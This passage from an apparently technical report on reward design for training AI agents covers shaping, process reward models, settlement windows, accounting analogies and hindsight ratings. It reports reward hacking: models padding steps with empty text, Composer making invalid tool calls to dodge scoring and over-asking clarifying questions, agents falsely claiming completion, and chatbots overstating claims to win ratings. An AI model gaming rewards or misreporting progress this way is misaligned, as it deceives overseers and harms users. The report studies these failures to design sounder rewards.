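A scorer that changes is more dangerous. Suppose a model scores a state 0.5 when the agent enters it, the designer updates the model, and the new version scores the same state 0.3 when the agent leaves. If the bonus subtracts the new score, the agent keeps 0.2 that it did not earn. The theorem in *HarnessMDP* (2026) allows a different score function at each step, provided that the bonus subtracts the old function's score for the state the agent is leaving. The training program should therefore store the number it adds when the agent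 enters a state and subtract that same number when the agent leaves.

Another way to avoid the problem is to fix the scorer in advance. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model writes a progress function for each part of the task, and these functions together form Φ. If the functions stay fixed and final states score zero, errors in them can slow the agent's learning without changing which policy is best.

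### Keeping part of the score

The guarantee also means that shaping does little for methods that compare whole attempts. When γ is 1 and the final state has zero potential, shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to every attempt at the same task. Subtracting the group average removes that amount, so eight failed attempts still have equal scores and the agent learns nothing from them. *HarnessMDP* proves that the shaped objective equals the original minus a constant, and its experiments set every potential to zero and use only the final result. This kind of shaping helps mainly when the agent estimates how good each state is and updates those estimates step by step, as in the methods Wiewiora studied.

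Hu and colleagues wanted failed attempts to earn different rewards, so they deliberately broke the rule. Their agent earns 1 if it submits work that passes, plus 0.25 times the score of the final state. A pass earns 1.25, and a failure earns at most 0.25. But training favors the policy with the higher average reward. A policy that always reaches a score of 0.9 but never finishes averages 0.225, while one that passes 17% of the time and otherwise scores 0 averages only 0.2125. If the score had a weight of 1 instead of 0.25, the policy that never finishes would beat any policy that passes less than 45% of the time and otherwise scores 0.

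The score has to be hard to inflate because the agent keeps part of it. Hu and colleagues build each task by starting with a complete, correct solution, hiding it, and giving the agent a damaged version of the files. After every turn, a program compares the agent's files with the hidden solution. Each stage counts only as much as the least complete stage it depends on, so an agent can't earn credit for a final report built on unrepaired data. They accept a task only if 14 attempts to game the score all earn zero, and they keep the scoring program separate from the one that decides whether the work passes.

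They then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, in several ways and tested it on computing and mathematics tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark.

| Reward in training | Average graded score | Share of tasks solved at least once in five tries |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Final result only | 0.25 | 0.32 graded, 0.06 solved |
| Final result plus the score itself every turn | 0.29 | 0.06 |
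| Final result plus changes in the score | 0.29 | 0.11 |

In the second row, 0.32 is the average of the model's best graded scores over five tries, and 0.06 is the share of tasks it solved. Training on the final result alone thus brought no improvement over the untrained model. Rewarding changes in the score did help, but the evidence is weak. The fractions in the results imply a test set of 18 tasks, so the difference between 0.06 and 0.11 is one task. The reduction in computing time is clearer, since rewarding changes in the score took 9.0 GPU-hours per training step, compared with 16.7 for the final result alone.

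Giving the agent the score itself on every turn produced the same average, but more attempts ran out of room before submitting. With this reward, an agent earns more by staying in a good state than by finishing, much as the bicycle agent earned more by riding in circles.

### Scoring each step of an argument

Designers can check work on a synthetic data warehouse against a hidden solution, but they usually don't have one for the intermediate steps of a mathematical argument. They have therefore trained process reward models, which read an agent's solution and score each step.

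Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a step's score should be the change it makes in the chance of reaching a correct answer. They estimate this change by having a second model, the prover, complete the solution many times each from just before and just after the step. If the prover succeeds in 40% of completions before the step and 60% after it, the step earns 0.2. The prover's chance of success acts as a potential, and the agent is rewarded for changes in it.

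The choice of prover matters a great deal. If the prover is the agent itself, the updates are the same as with the outcome reward alone, because standard training already estimates how each step changes the agent's chance of success. Nearly every step scores zero if the prover is so strong that it can recover from any step, or so weak that it can recover from none. When the researchers rewarded the strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in it, the agents learned only to rephrase the question. Each rephrasing earned a high score because the prover could still solve the problem afterward.

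Training with a suitable prover needed about a fifth to a sixth as many samples as training with a model that scored only the final answer, and accuracy was more than 7% higher. The agents were small models solving mathematics problems with known answers, and they were still rewarded for the outcome. The results therefore support adding step scores to the outcome reward, not replacing it.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studied training in which the agent earns the sum of its step scores. A process reward model judged whether each step was correct, so the scores were not differences and did not cancel. The agent could make up for a wrong step by adding several safe ones. It learned to write preliminary thoughts, which scored well, without solving the problem. Training collapsed at its 25th step, and by the 80th the average benchmark score had fallen from 39.5 before training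 to about 30.

Their alternative values an attempt by its worst step. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and −0.5 has a sum of 2.2, and each further safe step would raise that sum, but the minimum would stay at −0.5. With this change, training remained stable for more than 200 training steps and reached about the same accuracy as training on verified answers, in roughly 30% as many steps.

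The minimum delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. At step 270 the process scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Some responses contained no wrong steps because they were empty or said only "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday". In another set-up, the model put its whole solution into one enormous step.

Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems stabilized training and raised the average over five benchmarks to 53.3, compared with 48.3 for verified answers alone. Nearly all of that difference came from AMC23, where the score was 82.5 rather than 60. Stability is therefore a better reason to mix in verified answers than the higher average.

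DeepSeek decided against process reward models for its reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that reward models can be hacked in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes computing time and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports two other reasons: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek did use reward models for helpfulness and safety, but it limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to hacking.

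Later work supports the caution. In *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), agents trained only on process scores earned nearly perfect ones while solving fewer than 4% of competition problems. Such problems were already very hard for the small model the agents started from, so the result shows that scores rose without ability, not that training reduced ability. One reward model scored each attempt by its weakest step, as Cheng and colleagues recommend, and the agent learned to avoid errors by writing very little of substance.

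*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every added shaping term gives the agent something new to exploit. Potential-based shaping with a final score of zero is an exception in that it doesn't change the best policy, because the agent can't gain any net reward from it. Process scores that the agent keeps can change the best policy, so they need a verified outcome alongside them.

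### When the agent reports its own progress

The easiest progress score to obtain is the agent's own estimate. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first asked models to estimate their progress before each action in WebShop, the simulated online shop. Success fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. Showing the models examples with progress estimates made after the result was known raised success to 59.6% and 47.3%. Some of that gain came from the examples themselves, since success was 57.8% and 45.3% when random numbers replaced the progress estimates.

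They then built a training method that uses progress estimates made in hindsight. After each attempt, the agent learns the outcome and rates its progress at every step with a number p between 0 and 1. It earns a bonus of β(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ) for each step, where β sets the size of the bonus. These bonuses add up to β(p_T − p₁), and the method does not deduct this total at the end. An agent that always rated its first step 0 and its last step 1 would therefore earn the full β, even when it failed.

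Other parts of the reward limit this but don't rule it out. The agent earns more when its hindsight figures match the estimates it made during the attempt, and loses reward if its first estimate is not 0. It also loses reward if its last estimate after a success is not 1, but there is no matching penalty for a high last estimate after a failure. The main safeguard is that the agent knows the outcome. That seems to have been enough in these experiments, where success on WebShop rose by 6 to 12 percentage points and the estimates became better at separating successful attempts from failures, but longer training would be a harder test.

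Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, measured how accurate such reports are when no reward depends on them. They had customer-service agents on tau2-bench end each message with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. A program determined the correct label by replaying the conversation and inspecting the state of the simulated systems. Before the agent had acted, the program accepted either of the first two labels, because the state is the same in both cases.

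Of 11 models run on the full set of telecoms tasks, four usually left out the stage label. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 included it. Their labels were correct at more than 90% of checks before the agent acted and at 87% to 89% after it completed the task, but at only 6% to 12% in between. In the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels there named a stage the agent had already passed, and the other wrong labels marked the task complete too soon.

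Newer models made a different error. After the researchers removed formatting that had hidden its labels, GPT-6 Astra labeled every mid-task check correctly but only 48% of those after completion. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same pattern less strongly. When any of the three mislabeled a completed task, it named an earlier stage. The benchmark's definition of completion may explain part of this, since the models did worse on tasks that ended with a transfer to a human, which count as complete even though the customer's problem remains.

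Most of these errors understate progress, but that is little reassurance for a designer who plans to reward the reports, because a change in circumstances can lead agents to overstate progress even when they aren't rewarded for it. In a separate test with scripted conversations, the researchers took away a tool that the agent needed and told it that another system would handle the remaining step. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although no more of the task had been done.

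Wang and colleagues recommend checking a progress report against the state of the task wherever an independent record exists. If a designer used the labels as Φ and set the final score to zero, errors like GPT-5.5's would do little harm. But the score would stay flat while the agent worked and jump at the end, so it would offer hardly any guidance. If the agent kept its final score, a false claim of completion would earn as much progress credit as a true one.

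## How long to wait and how much credit to hold back

A result can pass every check and later turn out to have failed. A customer may reopen a ticket after three days, or a maintainer may find after a month that a fix broke something else. To allow for this, a designer can set a settlement window, the time between apparent completion and final credit. The designer can also give part of the credit at once and keep the rest as a holdback until the outcome settles. Retailers have a similar problem with goods that customers may return, and the accounting rule for such sales is precise enough to try on support tickets.

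### Recording only what will probably last

The price in many contracts depends on later events, such as returns, penalties for delay or a bonus for good work. Accountants call the uncertain part variable consideration. Under paragraphs 50 to 59 of IFRS 15, a company estimates this amount and then works out how much of the estimate it may record.

The IASB allows two kinds of estimate, and the company has to use whichever it expects to predict the payment better. The expected value is the average of the possible amounts, weighted by their probabilities, and suits a large number of similar contracts. The most likely amount is the possible amount with the highest probability, and may suit a contract that can end in only two ways. Suppose a builder has a 60% chance of earning a $150,000 bonus and otherwise gets no bonus. The most likely amount is $150,000, and the expected value is $90,000,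 even though the builder will receive either $150,000 or nothing.

The company may then record the estimate only to the extent that it is "highly probable" that it will not have to reverse a significant part of its revenue later. At 60%, the builder would presumably record none of the bonus. A reversal is more likely or larger when, for example, the amount depends on events outside the company's influence or stays uncertain for a long time, or when the company has little experience of similar contracts. The company repeats the assessment at the end of every reporting period.

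The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 15 Revenue from Contracts with Customers Illustrative Examples* applies the rule to a company that sells 100 products for 100 each. Each product cost the company 60. Customers pay immediately and can return an unused product within 30 days for a full refund. The company expects three returns.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cash received | 100 × 100 | 10,000 |
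| Revenue | 97 × 100 | 9,700 |
| Refund liability | 3 × 100 | 300 |
| Right to recover returned goods | 3 × 60 | 180 |

The refund liability is money the company holds but expects to give back. The company can record the whole 9,700 on the day of sale because it has long experience with this product and these customers, and because the uncertainty lasts only 30 days. If customers return five products instead of three, the company reduces revenue by 200.

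A company records less revenue when its evidence is weaker. In another example, a supplier ships goods with a list price of 100,000 and expects to receive 60,000 after giving the distributor a 40% discount. But the market is volatile, and past discounts ranged from 20% to 60%. The supplier records 50,000, because current market information suggests the discount could be as large as 50%. In a third example, a company sells a new product with a 90-day right of return and has no evidence about how many customers will use it. It records no revenue until the 90 days are over.

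We argue that an agent in training is more like a retailer's new product than a familiar one. Past returns of a familiar product are a good guide to future returns because the product stays the same. Each round of training changes the agent, so last week's reopening rate describes a slightly different policy. By that reasoning, the designer should normally wait for the window to end before giving credit.

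The analogy fails for the refund liability because a designer cannot take back a reward as easily as a company refunds 300. The closest equivalent is to keep the attempt in a queue and train on it only once the outcome has settled.

### How long a ticket takes to settle

In the earlier example, policy A closes 70 of 100 tickets and customers reopen 5 of them, while policy B closes 95 and customers reopen 40. Suppose that half of the remaining reopenings appear every three days. After t days, the share still to come is x = 2^(−t/3). If the reward counts tickets that are closed and have not reopened so far, the two policies earn

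A: 65 + 5x

B: 55 + 40x

| Days waited | Reopenings still to come | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70 | 95 |
| 3 | 50% | 67.5 | 75 |
| 5.4 | 29% | 66.4 | 66.4 |
| 7 | 20% | 66.0 | 62.9 |
| 14 | 4% | 65.2 | 56.6 |
| 30 | 0.1% | 65.0 | 55.0 |

The two are equal when 35x = 10, which happens after about 5.4 days. With a shorter window, training wrongly favours B, even at three days, when half of the reopenings have been caught. Just after 5.4 days, training favours A, but only weakly. A needs 15.4 days to build up 90% of its final ten-ticket lead.

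The crossing point depends on how close the policies are. At that point, x equals the difference in settled tickets divided by the difference in reopenings, here 10/35. If customers reopened only 31 of B's tickets, B would settle 64, one fewer than A, and would stay ahead for 14 days. Nearly equal policies therefore take longer to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one does less harm.

The calculation assumes that problems surface equally fast under both policies. If B's reopenings took twice as long to appear, with half of the remainder arriving every six days, B would lead for 11.7 days. So an agent can gain from a fixed window by producing failures that customers notice late, even if it solves no more problems. A designer can check for this by tracking a sample of tickets well beyond the window.

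### Average holdbacks and individual settlement

Instead of waiting, a designer might copy the retailer and deduct the expected reopenings. Customers reopen 45 of the 165 tickets that the two policies close, or 27.3%. Reducing both scores by that rate gives A 50.9 and B 69.1.

Those figures add up to 120, the number of tickets that settle. They would be fine as accounts, because an investor mostly wants the total, but they are no better than before as rewards, since B leads by the same proportion. Multiplying every reward by 0.727 changes the size of the updates but not their direction. The holdback would have no effect in some training methods, because they divide each score by the spread of scores in its group.

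Estimating the most likely amount for each ticket is no improvement. About 93% of A's closed tickets and 58% of B's stay closed, so success is the most likely outcome under either policy. Every closed ticket would earn full credit, as if there were no holdback.

Deducting each policy's own reopening rate would give the right scores, 65 and 55. But in training, one model uses a mixture of approaches, and the designer usually can't tell in advance which tickets it handled in B's way. The reward changes what the model learns only if credit depends on what happened to each ticket, so that attempts that led to reopened tickets lose credit and the others keep it.

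Settling cases individually may still not be enough if the holdback is small. Suppose the agent receives a share 1 − h of the credit when it closes a ticket, and the remaining h if the ticket is still closed at the end of a long window. The totals are 70 − 5h for A and 95 − 40h for B, so A leads only if h is more than 5/7, or about 71%. In general, the holdback must exceed the ratio of extra closures to extra reopenings, here 25/35.

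Construction contracts use holdbacks too. In an example from the IFRS Foundation, the customer withholds a set percentage of each milestone payment until the building is complete. A modest percentage may work there because the builder also has a legal duty to finish and a reputation to protect. The agent's training depends only on the reward, so the holdback must provide all the incentive to finish.

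Splitting the credit also means updating the model twice on the same attempt, the second time after its weights have changed. Holding back all the credit and updating once is simpler, so splitting is only worthwhile if the early credit noticeably speeds up learning.

### What waiting costs

A two-week window delays the first update by two weeks. After that, verdicts can arrive as often as they would without a window, but each is about an attempt made two weeks earlier. The agent may behave quite differently by then, which is a problem because the standard update assumes that its data is on-policy, meaning that the current model produced it. Data from an older version is called off-policy.

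One correction is to weight each old attempt by the probability that the current model would produce it, divided by the probability under the old model. This becomes unstable for long attempts because the ratios for individual tokens multiply. If the current model is 1% less likely to choose each of 1,000 tokens, the attempt gets a weight of about 0.00004. If it is 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000, and that attempt far outweighs the others. Developers often cap the ratios, which keeps the updates stable but makes the correction inexact.

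A longer window also picks up more events that have nothing to do with the agent's work. Suppose that 2% of the tickets still closed reopen each week because the customer has a new question and writes in the old thread. A's lead over B after t days is then

(10 − 35x) × 0.98^(t/7)

The lead is 8.3 tickets after two weeks, peaks at about 9.2 around day 24, and falls to 5.9 by day 180. Unrelated reopenings don't favour either policy, but they randomly remove credit from good work, which makes each verdict less informative. The peak is fairly flat, with a lead of 9.0 at day 35, so the designer doesn't have to find the exact day. A reasonable method is to plot reopenings per day, which should fall at first and then level off at a background rate, and to end the window soon after the curve flattens.

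### Training on live users at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses short windows to train its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains the agent on users' reactions. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, and tests the new version for regressions before releasing it. A cycle takes about five hours, and users typically respond within an hour of an edit.

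Jackson and colleagues give the outdated-model problem as the main reason for this speed. Even with fresh data, the reward is noisy and training needs large batches. Older data would make training harder still and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. If Cursor kept its five-hour cycle but waited two weeks for each outcome, it would be judging a version 67 releases old.

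Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar precautions in simulated tasks, where each attempt is judged as soon as it ends. The model can change during a long attempt, so the system can load new weights partway through, and the later tokens then come from a more recent version.

In a live-user test comparing versions of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often after this training. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not state how long an edit had to last to count as persisting, or how uncertain these figures are. Feedback within an hour can show that a user rejected an edit, but not most bugs that take a week to appear.

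Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One took advantage of how Cursor originally discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failure didn't count. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

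Composer's other method was to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so code it did not write could not lower its score. Some clarifying questions are useful, but under this reward, asking another one never became a disadvantage. The rate of editing would have dropped sharply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

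Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when the agent isn't helping. This is plausible for failures that users see quickly, but less so for failures that appear after the reward is final. Cursor found the excess of questions by watching the editing rate.

Both tricks worked because some attempts were never scored. Settlement windows create the same problem if the designer drops tickets that are still open when the window ends, because an agent can then avoid a bad score by keeping difficult tickets open. Every attempt therefore needs a score by a fixed deadline, even if it never reached an outcome. Scoring all unfinished attempts as failures would be simple, but it would penalize an agent when a customer is slow to reply.

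Jackson and colleagues expect the user feedback Cursor receives to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, because users may return only every few hours. They also expect it to become clearer, because users will be judging a complete result.

### How long agent-written code lasts

It takes much longer to find out whether a code change worked than whether a support ticket was resolved. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) took 4,505 merged changes by coding agents from a dataset covering late 2024 to mid-2025 and followed each for 30 days after the merge. They looked for later bug fixes that touched the same files, then used a language model, checked against human labels, to decide whether each fix corrected the agent's change. By this test, 4.5% of the changes needed a fix within 30 days, and a one-week window would have missed half of those.

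The odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for human changes in the same projects, with a wide plausible range (1.10 to 2.39). The true rates are probably higher for both groups, because the search covered only fixes in the same dataset.

Of the 1,032 changes followed by a fix to the same file, only 203 had a verified fix. Without the check on each fix, a reward that treated any later fix in the file as a reversal would have wrongly penalized about four changes for every one it penalized correctly.

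Bugs also keep appearing after the first month. Xia and Miller found that bug fixes changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines within 180 days of merging. Fixes accumulated fastest in the first few weeks for both groups.

Full reverts, where a project undoes a change completely, are easier to detect but provide little information. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), projects reverted about 1.1% of commits (saved sets of changes) by Claude Code and 1.38% of those by another agent, OpenHands. Claude Code's rate was 32% lower than the rate for human commits, while OpenHands's was 34% higher. Xia and Miller's estimate of the difference between agents and people was too imprecise to show which had more reverts.

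Tracking how long lines of code survive gives far more data but measures something else. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines in 215 projects until the end of 2025. By then, later commits had changed 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of human lines, with each merged change weighted equally. Among the lines that changed, the median time to the first change was about 40 days.

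How agents compared with people depended on the window. The table shows how quickly agents' lines changed relative to human lines in the same project, and a value of 1 means they changed equally fast.

| Time since merging | Relative rate of change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First 14 days | 1.01 | 0.83 to 1.23 |
| Day 14 to day 90 | 0.85 | 0.72 to 1.01 |
| After day 90 | 0.65 | 0.53 to 0.80 |

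Researchers who stopped tracking the code after two weeks would have found no difference between agents' and human code, while those who continued would have concluded that agents' code lasts longer. Even that conclusion is uncertain, because projects merged much of the agents' code later in the year. When Rahman and colleagues compared code from the main group of agents with human code merged in the same project and month, the difference was close to zero, with a wide margin of error.

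The survival of an agent's lines would be a poor reward signal. Of the commits that changed agents' lines, 35.6% were corrections and 38.3% were improvements such as new features and tidier code, so a changed line was not necessarily faulty. An agent could also score well on survival by writing code that nobody uses.

The unit of credit should also be chosen carefully, because one event can change thousands of lines. Over a third of the human lines in the full data were in third-party or automatically generated files, which projects often replace all at once. When every line counted equally, including those files raised the share of changed human lines from 30.1% to 50.3%.

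In a later reanalysis of the same projects, Rahman and colleagues tried 22 ways of comparing code from the agent Devin with human code across projects. Devin's code changed sooner in 15 of these comparisons when they treated each line as independent evidence, but in only three after they accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together. One verdict per merged change is therefore safer for training than one per line.

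### Choosing a window for code

A designer should probably improve the check at merging before adding a long wait. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed automated tests, so giving credit when a careful maintainer approves a change, rather than when it passes tests, would alter many verdicts. Waiting another 30 days would alter only about 4.5% of verdicts, going by the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues verified.

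Rare reversals are also hard to learn from. To detect a fall in the fix rate from 4.5% to 4.0% by the usual statistical standards, a designer would need about 25,000 merged changes from each version of the agent. A project can merge only one solution to a given bug, so the designer can't have the agent attempt the same task eight times and track how each solution holds up in the real project.

The low average could mislead, however, because it comes from agents whose developers may not have rewarded merging directly. Training on merges could raise the number of later fixes. As with the tickets, the relevant figure is how much the rate differs between the behaviours the agent could learn. The rate also varies by project. Xia and Miller found that each 10-point increase in the share of changes a project merged without review went with a roughly 6% higher rate of later changes to agents' code,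 relative to human code. Projects that rarely review code therefore need a longer waiting period or someone to review the agent's changes.

For a project with careful review, we suggest giving credit at approval and following a random sample of approved changes for at least 30 days, counting only reverts and fixes that someone has traced to the agent's change. If the rate of these rises from one version of the agent to the next, the designer has grounds to hold back credit until the end of the follow-up period.

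### Learning from results that arrive late

Some methods make late rewards easier to learn from without making them arrive sooner. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) trains a separate model to predict the final return from the steps so far. Each step's reward is the change it makes in that prediction. These rewards add up to the original return, and the researchers proved that this kind of redistribution leaves the best policies unchanged. On artificial tasks with long delays, RUDDER learned much faster than several standard methods.

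Like other methods of temporal credit assignment, RUDDER still needs a reward based on the settled outcome. It also cannot trace a reopening to a cause that left no sign in the transcript.

Researchers who train models to forecast public events can avoid the wait by scoring forecasts on questions that have already resolved, provided the model sees only information from before the outcome. Turtel and colleagues did this in 2025 with questions from a prediction market. The method works because a forecast does not normally affect the event. A support agent's reply does affect what the customer does next, so an old ticket shows only how the customer reacted to somebody else's reply. Designers can use old tickets to train a model to predict reopenings, but they need a real or simulated customer to try a new reply.

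A designer could also shorten the wait for results that cannot be undone. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to identify these results without human labels. They train a model to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. If the order is easy to predict, as with a whole vase and a broken one, the change is probably irreversible. If the two states occur in either order, as with an open door and a closed one, the agent can probably reverse the change.

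Their tests used games and simple control problems. Applying the method to settlement windows is this report's extension. The estimate depends on the training data. If customers rarely reopened tickets in the recorded runs, closing a ticket would look irreversible even though any customer could undo it with one message. An irreversible result can also be a bad one. A payment to the wrong account may be final within seconds, so a short window is safe only if the verifier has already checked that the result is right.

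## Rewarding a forecast of the outcome

Some results arrive too late for any settlement window. A student who asks a chatbot which degree to take may not know for ten years whether the advice was good, and no developer can wait that long to reward the attempt. The reward then has to be based on a prediction of the result, which might come from the user, a reviewer, another model or a market. A skilled forecaster helps, but training also needs a forecast that the agent can't raise without improving the result.

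### Paying managers for sales or for market value

Accountants have two main ways to value goods that a company has made but not yet sold. Under the realization principle, the goods stay in the books at cost, and the company records a profit only when it sells them. Under mark-to-market accounting, the company revalues the goods at the current market price each period and records the change as profit or loss, even without a sale.

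*Revenue Recognition in a Multiperiod Agency Setting* (Dutta and Zhang, 2002) compares these rules in a model where owners use the accounts to judge and reward a manager. The manager needs incentives both to produce the right amount and to work hard. Under the realization principle, a single performance measure built from the accounts can provide both. A single measure can't do this under mark-to-market accounting, because market values reflect what people expect the manager to achieve rather than what the manager has achieved. Dutta and Zhang accept that market values are sensible for valuing the firm.

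An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. A manager makes 100 items in the first year at a cost of 60 each, when the market price is 100. In the second year the manager can sell them all for 100 each with some effort, or for 90 each with none. The manager's bonus is 10% of each year's profit, and nothing is deducted for a loss.

| | Bonus in year 1 | Bonus in year 2 with effort | Bonus in year 2 without effort |
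|---|---|---|---|
| Realization | 0 | 400 | 300 |
| Mark-to-market | 400 | 0 | 0 |

With mark-to-market accounting, the manager collects the whole bonus before selling anything. If the manager never has to repay a bonus, there is then no reason to sell well. If the owners instead deducted 10% of the second-year loss, selling badly would cost the manager 100 under either rule. A reward in training is like the bonus without deductions, unless the designer adds a later penalty.

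Dutta and Zhang also considered managers who control when the firm sells. Such a manager could make the accounts show only gains by selling the goods that have gained value and keeping the ones that have lost it. The better rule in this setting is "lower of cost or market", which values unsold goods at cost unless their market value is lower. This rule counts expected losses immediately but expected gains only after a sale.

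By analogy, a designer could let a model's forecast reduce an agent's credit but never increase it. The agent would lose credit immediately for a ticket forecast to fail, but would earn nothing for one forecast to succeed until the ticket settled. It would then gain less by keeping difficult tickets open. The analogy fails for an agent that rarely succeeds, because the agent would lose credit early on nearly every ticket and learn little from it.

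### Enron's video venture

In April 2000, the broadband subsidiary of the energy company Enron agreed to stream films to customers of Blockbuster, a chain of video shops. The SEC's *Complaint* against two of the subsidiary's executives alleges that Enron did not yet have the technology to do this. Blockbuster lacked the digital rights to new films and warned that getting them could take years.

By late summer the subsidiary expected to miss its profit target. According to the SEC, it estimated the revenue it would earn over the life of the contract, moved the contract into a joint venture, and sold part of its stake at a price based on that estimate. It recorded earnings of $53 million in the last quarter of 2000 and $58 million in the first quarter of 2001. Enron and Blockbuster ended the contract on 9 March 2001, before that quarter was over.

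A sale is normally good evidence of value because the buyer loses money if the forecast is wrong. This deal was a sale on paper, so the realization principle might seem to allow it. But the SEC alleges that Enron removed the buyer's risk by promising to return its venture partner's money with a fixed profit, and by orally guaranteeing the bank behind the buyer against loss. Nobody outside Enron then had much reason to question the forecast, which came from the people who needed the earnings.

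A designer can make a similar mistake by adding a second model to confirm an agent's forecast and rewarding that model for agreeing. Its approval then adds no more evidence than the guaranteed buyer's money did.

### The case for market values

Waiting for sales also has a drawback. A manager who earns a bonus only on realized gains has a reason to sell the firm's best assets early, even at a discount, just to prove that they were good. Economists call this gains trading.

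Plantin and Tirole (2017), in *Marking to Market versus Taking to Market*, modelled the choice between the two kinds of evidence. A manager picks a project, and the owners must decide how to reward the manager before the project pays off. They can look at the prices of similar assets, which costs nothing but is an unreliable guide to this project's value. They can also let the manager sell the project to an informed buyer, which reveals its value but usually brings in less than the project is worth.

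Under the best contract in the model, the manager gets the reward if the market signal is above a certain threshold. If the signal is lower, the manager may try to sell the project, and gets the reward if a buyer pays at least a set minimum. Offers alone do not count, because the manager could arrange fake ones.

Relying on the signal means that some managers earn rewards through luck. Suppose hard work raises the chance of picking a good project from 60% to 80% but requires the manager to give up leisure worth 0.1. If the owners could see the result in time, a bonus of 0.5 for each good project would be just enough to motivate hard work, and would cost them 0.4 on average. If they see only a market signal, which clears the threshold for 70% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, hard work raises the chance of clearing it from 50% to 60%. The bonus must then be 1, and the average cost rises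 to 0.6.

The extra cost shrinks as the signal becomes more accurate. In an earlier version of *Marking to Market versus Taking to Market*, Plantin and Tirole (2015) conclude that it is better to value assets at market prices when market data are accurate, and to keep them at cost and let managers prove gains by selling when the data are noisy.

This can be reconciled with Dutta and Zhang's result. The market signal in Plantin and Tirole's model comes from other firms' sales, so the manager can improve it only by choosing a better project, whereas the valuation in Dutta and Zhang's model includes credit for work the manager is still expected to do. A forecast is safer to reward when it comes from evidence about similar cases and does not assume that the agent will finish the job properly.

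Plantin and Tirole also found that firms left to themselves rely too much on market values. Each firm uses the prices from other firms' sales and makes too few sales of its own, so prices become less informative for everyone. A model that forecasts whether tickets will reopen has a similar weakness, because it is useful only if somebody keeps following real tickets until they settle. The incentives are less similar, since a single training team both pays for that follow-up and benefits from it.

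### Ratings that reward high expectations

Most chatbots learn partly from forecasts that users or hired raters make. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more common. When people rate advice at the end of a conversation, they are forecasting how well it will work, mostly from information the chatbot gave them.

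Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this gives a chatbot two ways to earn a better rating. It can give better advice, or it can make the user expect more from the same advice. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating are

immediate rating = average of U(s, d) over the rater's beliefs about s

hindsight rating = average of U(s, d) over an independent model's beliefs about s

Here, s is the true state of the world, d is what the user decides to do, and U is how well that turns out for the user. The chatbot can change the rater's beliefs by what it says, but it cannot change the independent model's beliefs if that model never sees the conversation. It can influence d in both cases, so good advice still earns a better rating.

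Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, the product page does not state the resolution, and the true chance that it is 8K is 30%. Buying an 8K television is worth +1, buying one that isn't 8K is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot says the television is 8K and the shopper becomes 95% sure, the shopper expects a value of +0.9 from buying it, but the true expected value is −0.4. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, the shopper buys nothing and both values are 0. Immediate ratings therefore reward the unsupported claim, while hindsight ratings reward the admission.

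Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and letting people suffer them would sometimes be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. After the conversation, a language model plays the customer and decides what to buy, and another step reveals what the customer would then discover. The rater, which is also a language model in their training runs, compares the two chatbots only after seeing this.

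They also give a bound on what a rater misses by seeing only the first N steps of the consequences. With discount factor γ, the missing part can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and each step is worth between 0 and 1, the total can be at most 10. The bound is 9 when the rater sees only the first step, about 1.1 when the rater sees 20 more, and about 0.05 when the rater sees 50 more. The bound does not cover mistakes in the simulation.

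### What happened when shoppers saw the result

In the main experiments, a chatbot advised customers who each required one particular feature. Only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a product with the feature scored the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid. The table shows the results for one small model, Llama-2-7B, after training with each kind of feedback.

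| Feedback in training | Customer's rating (−1 to 1) | Actual benefit to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After consequences simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
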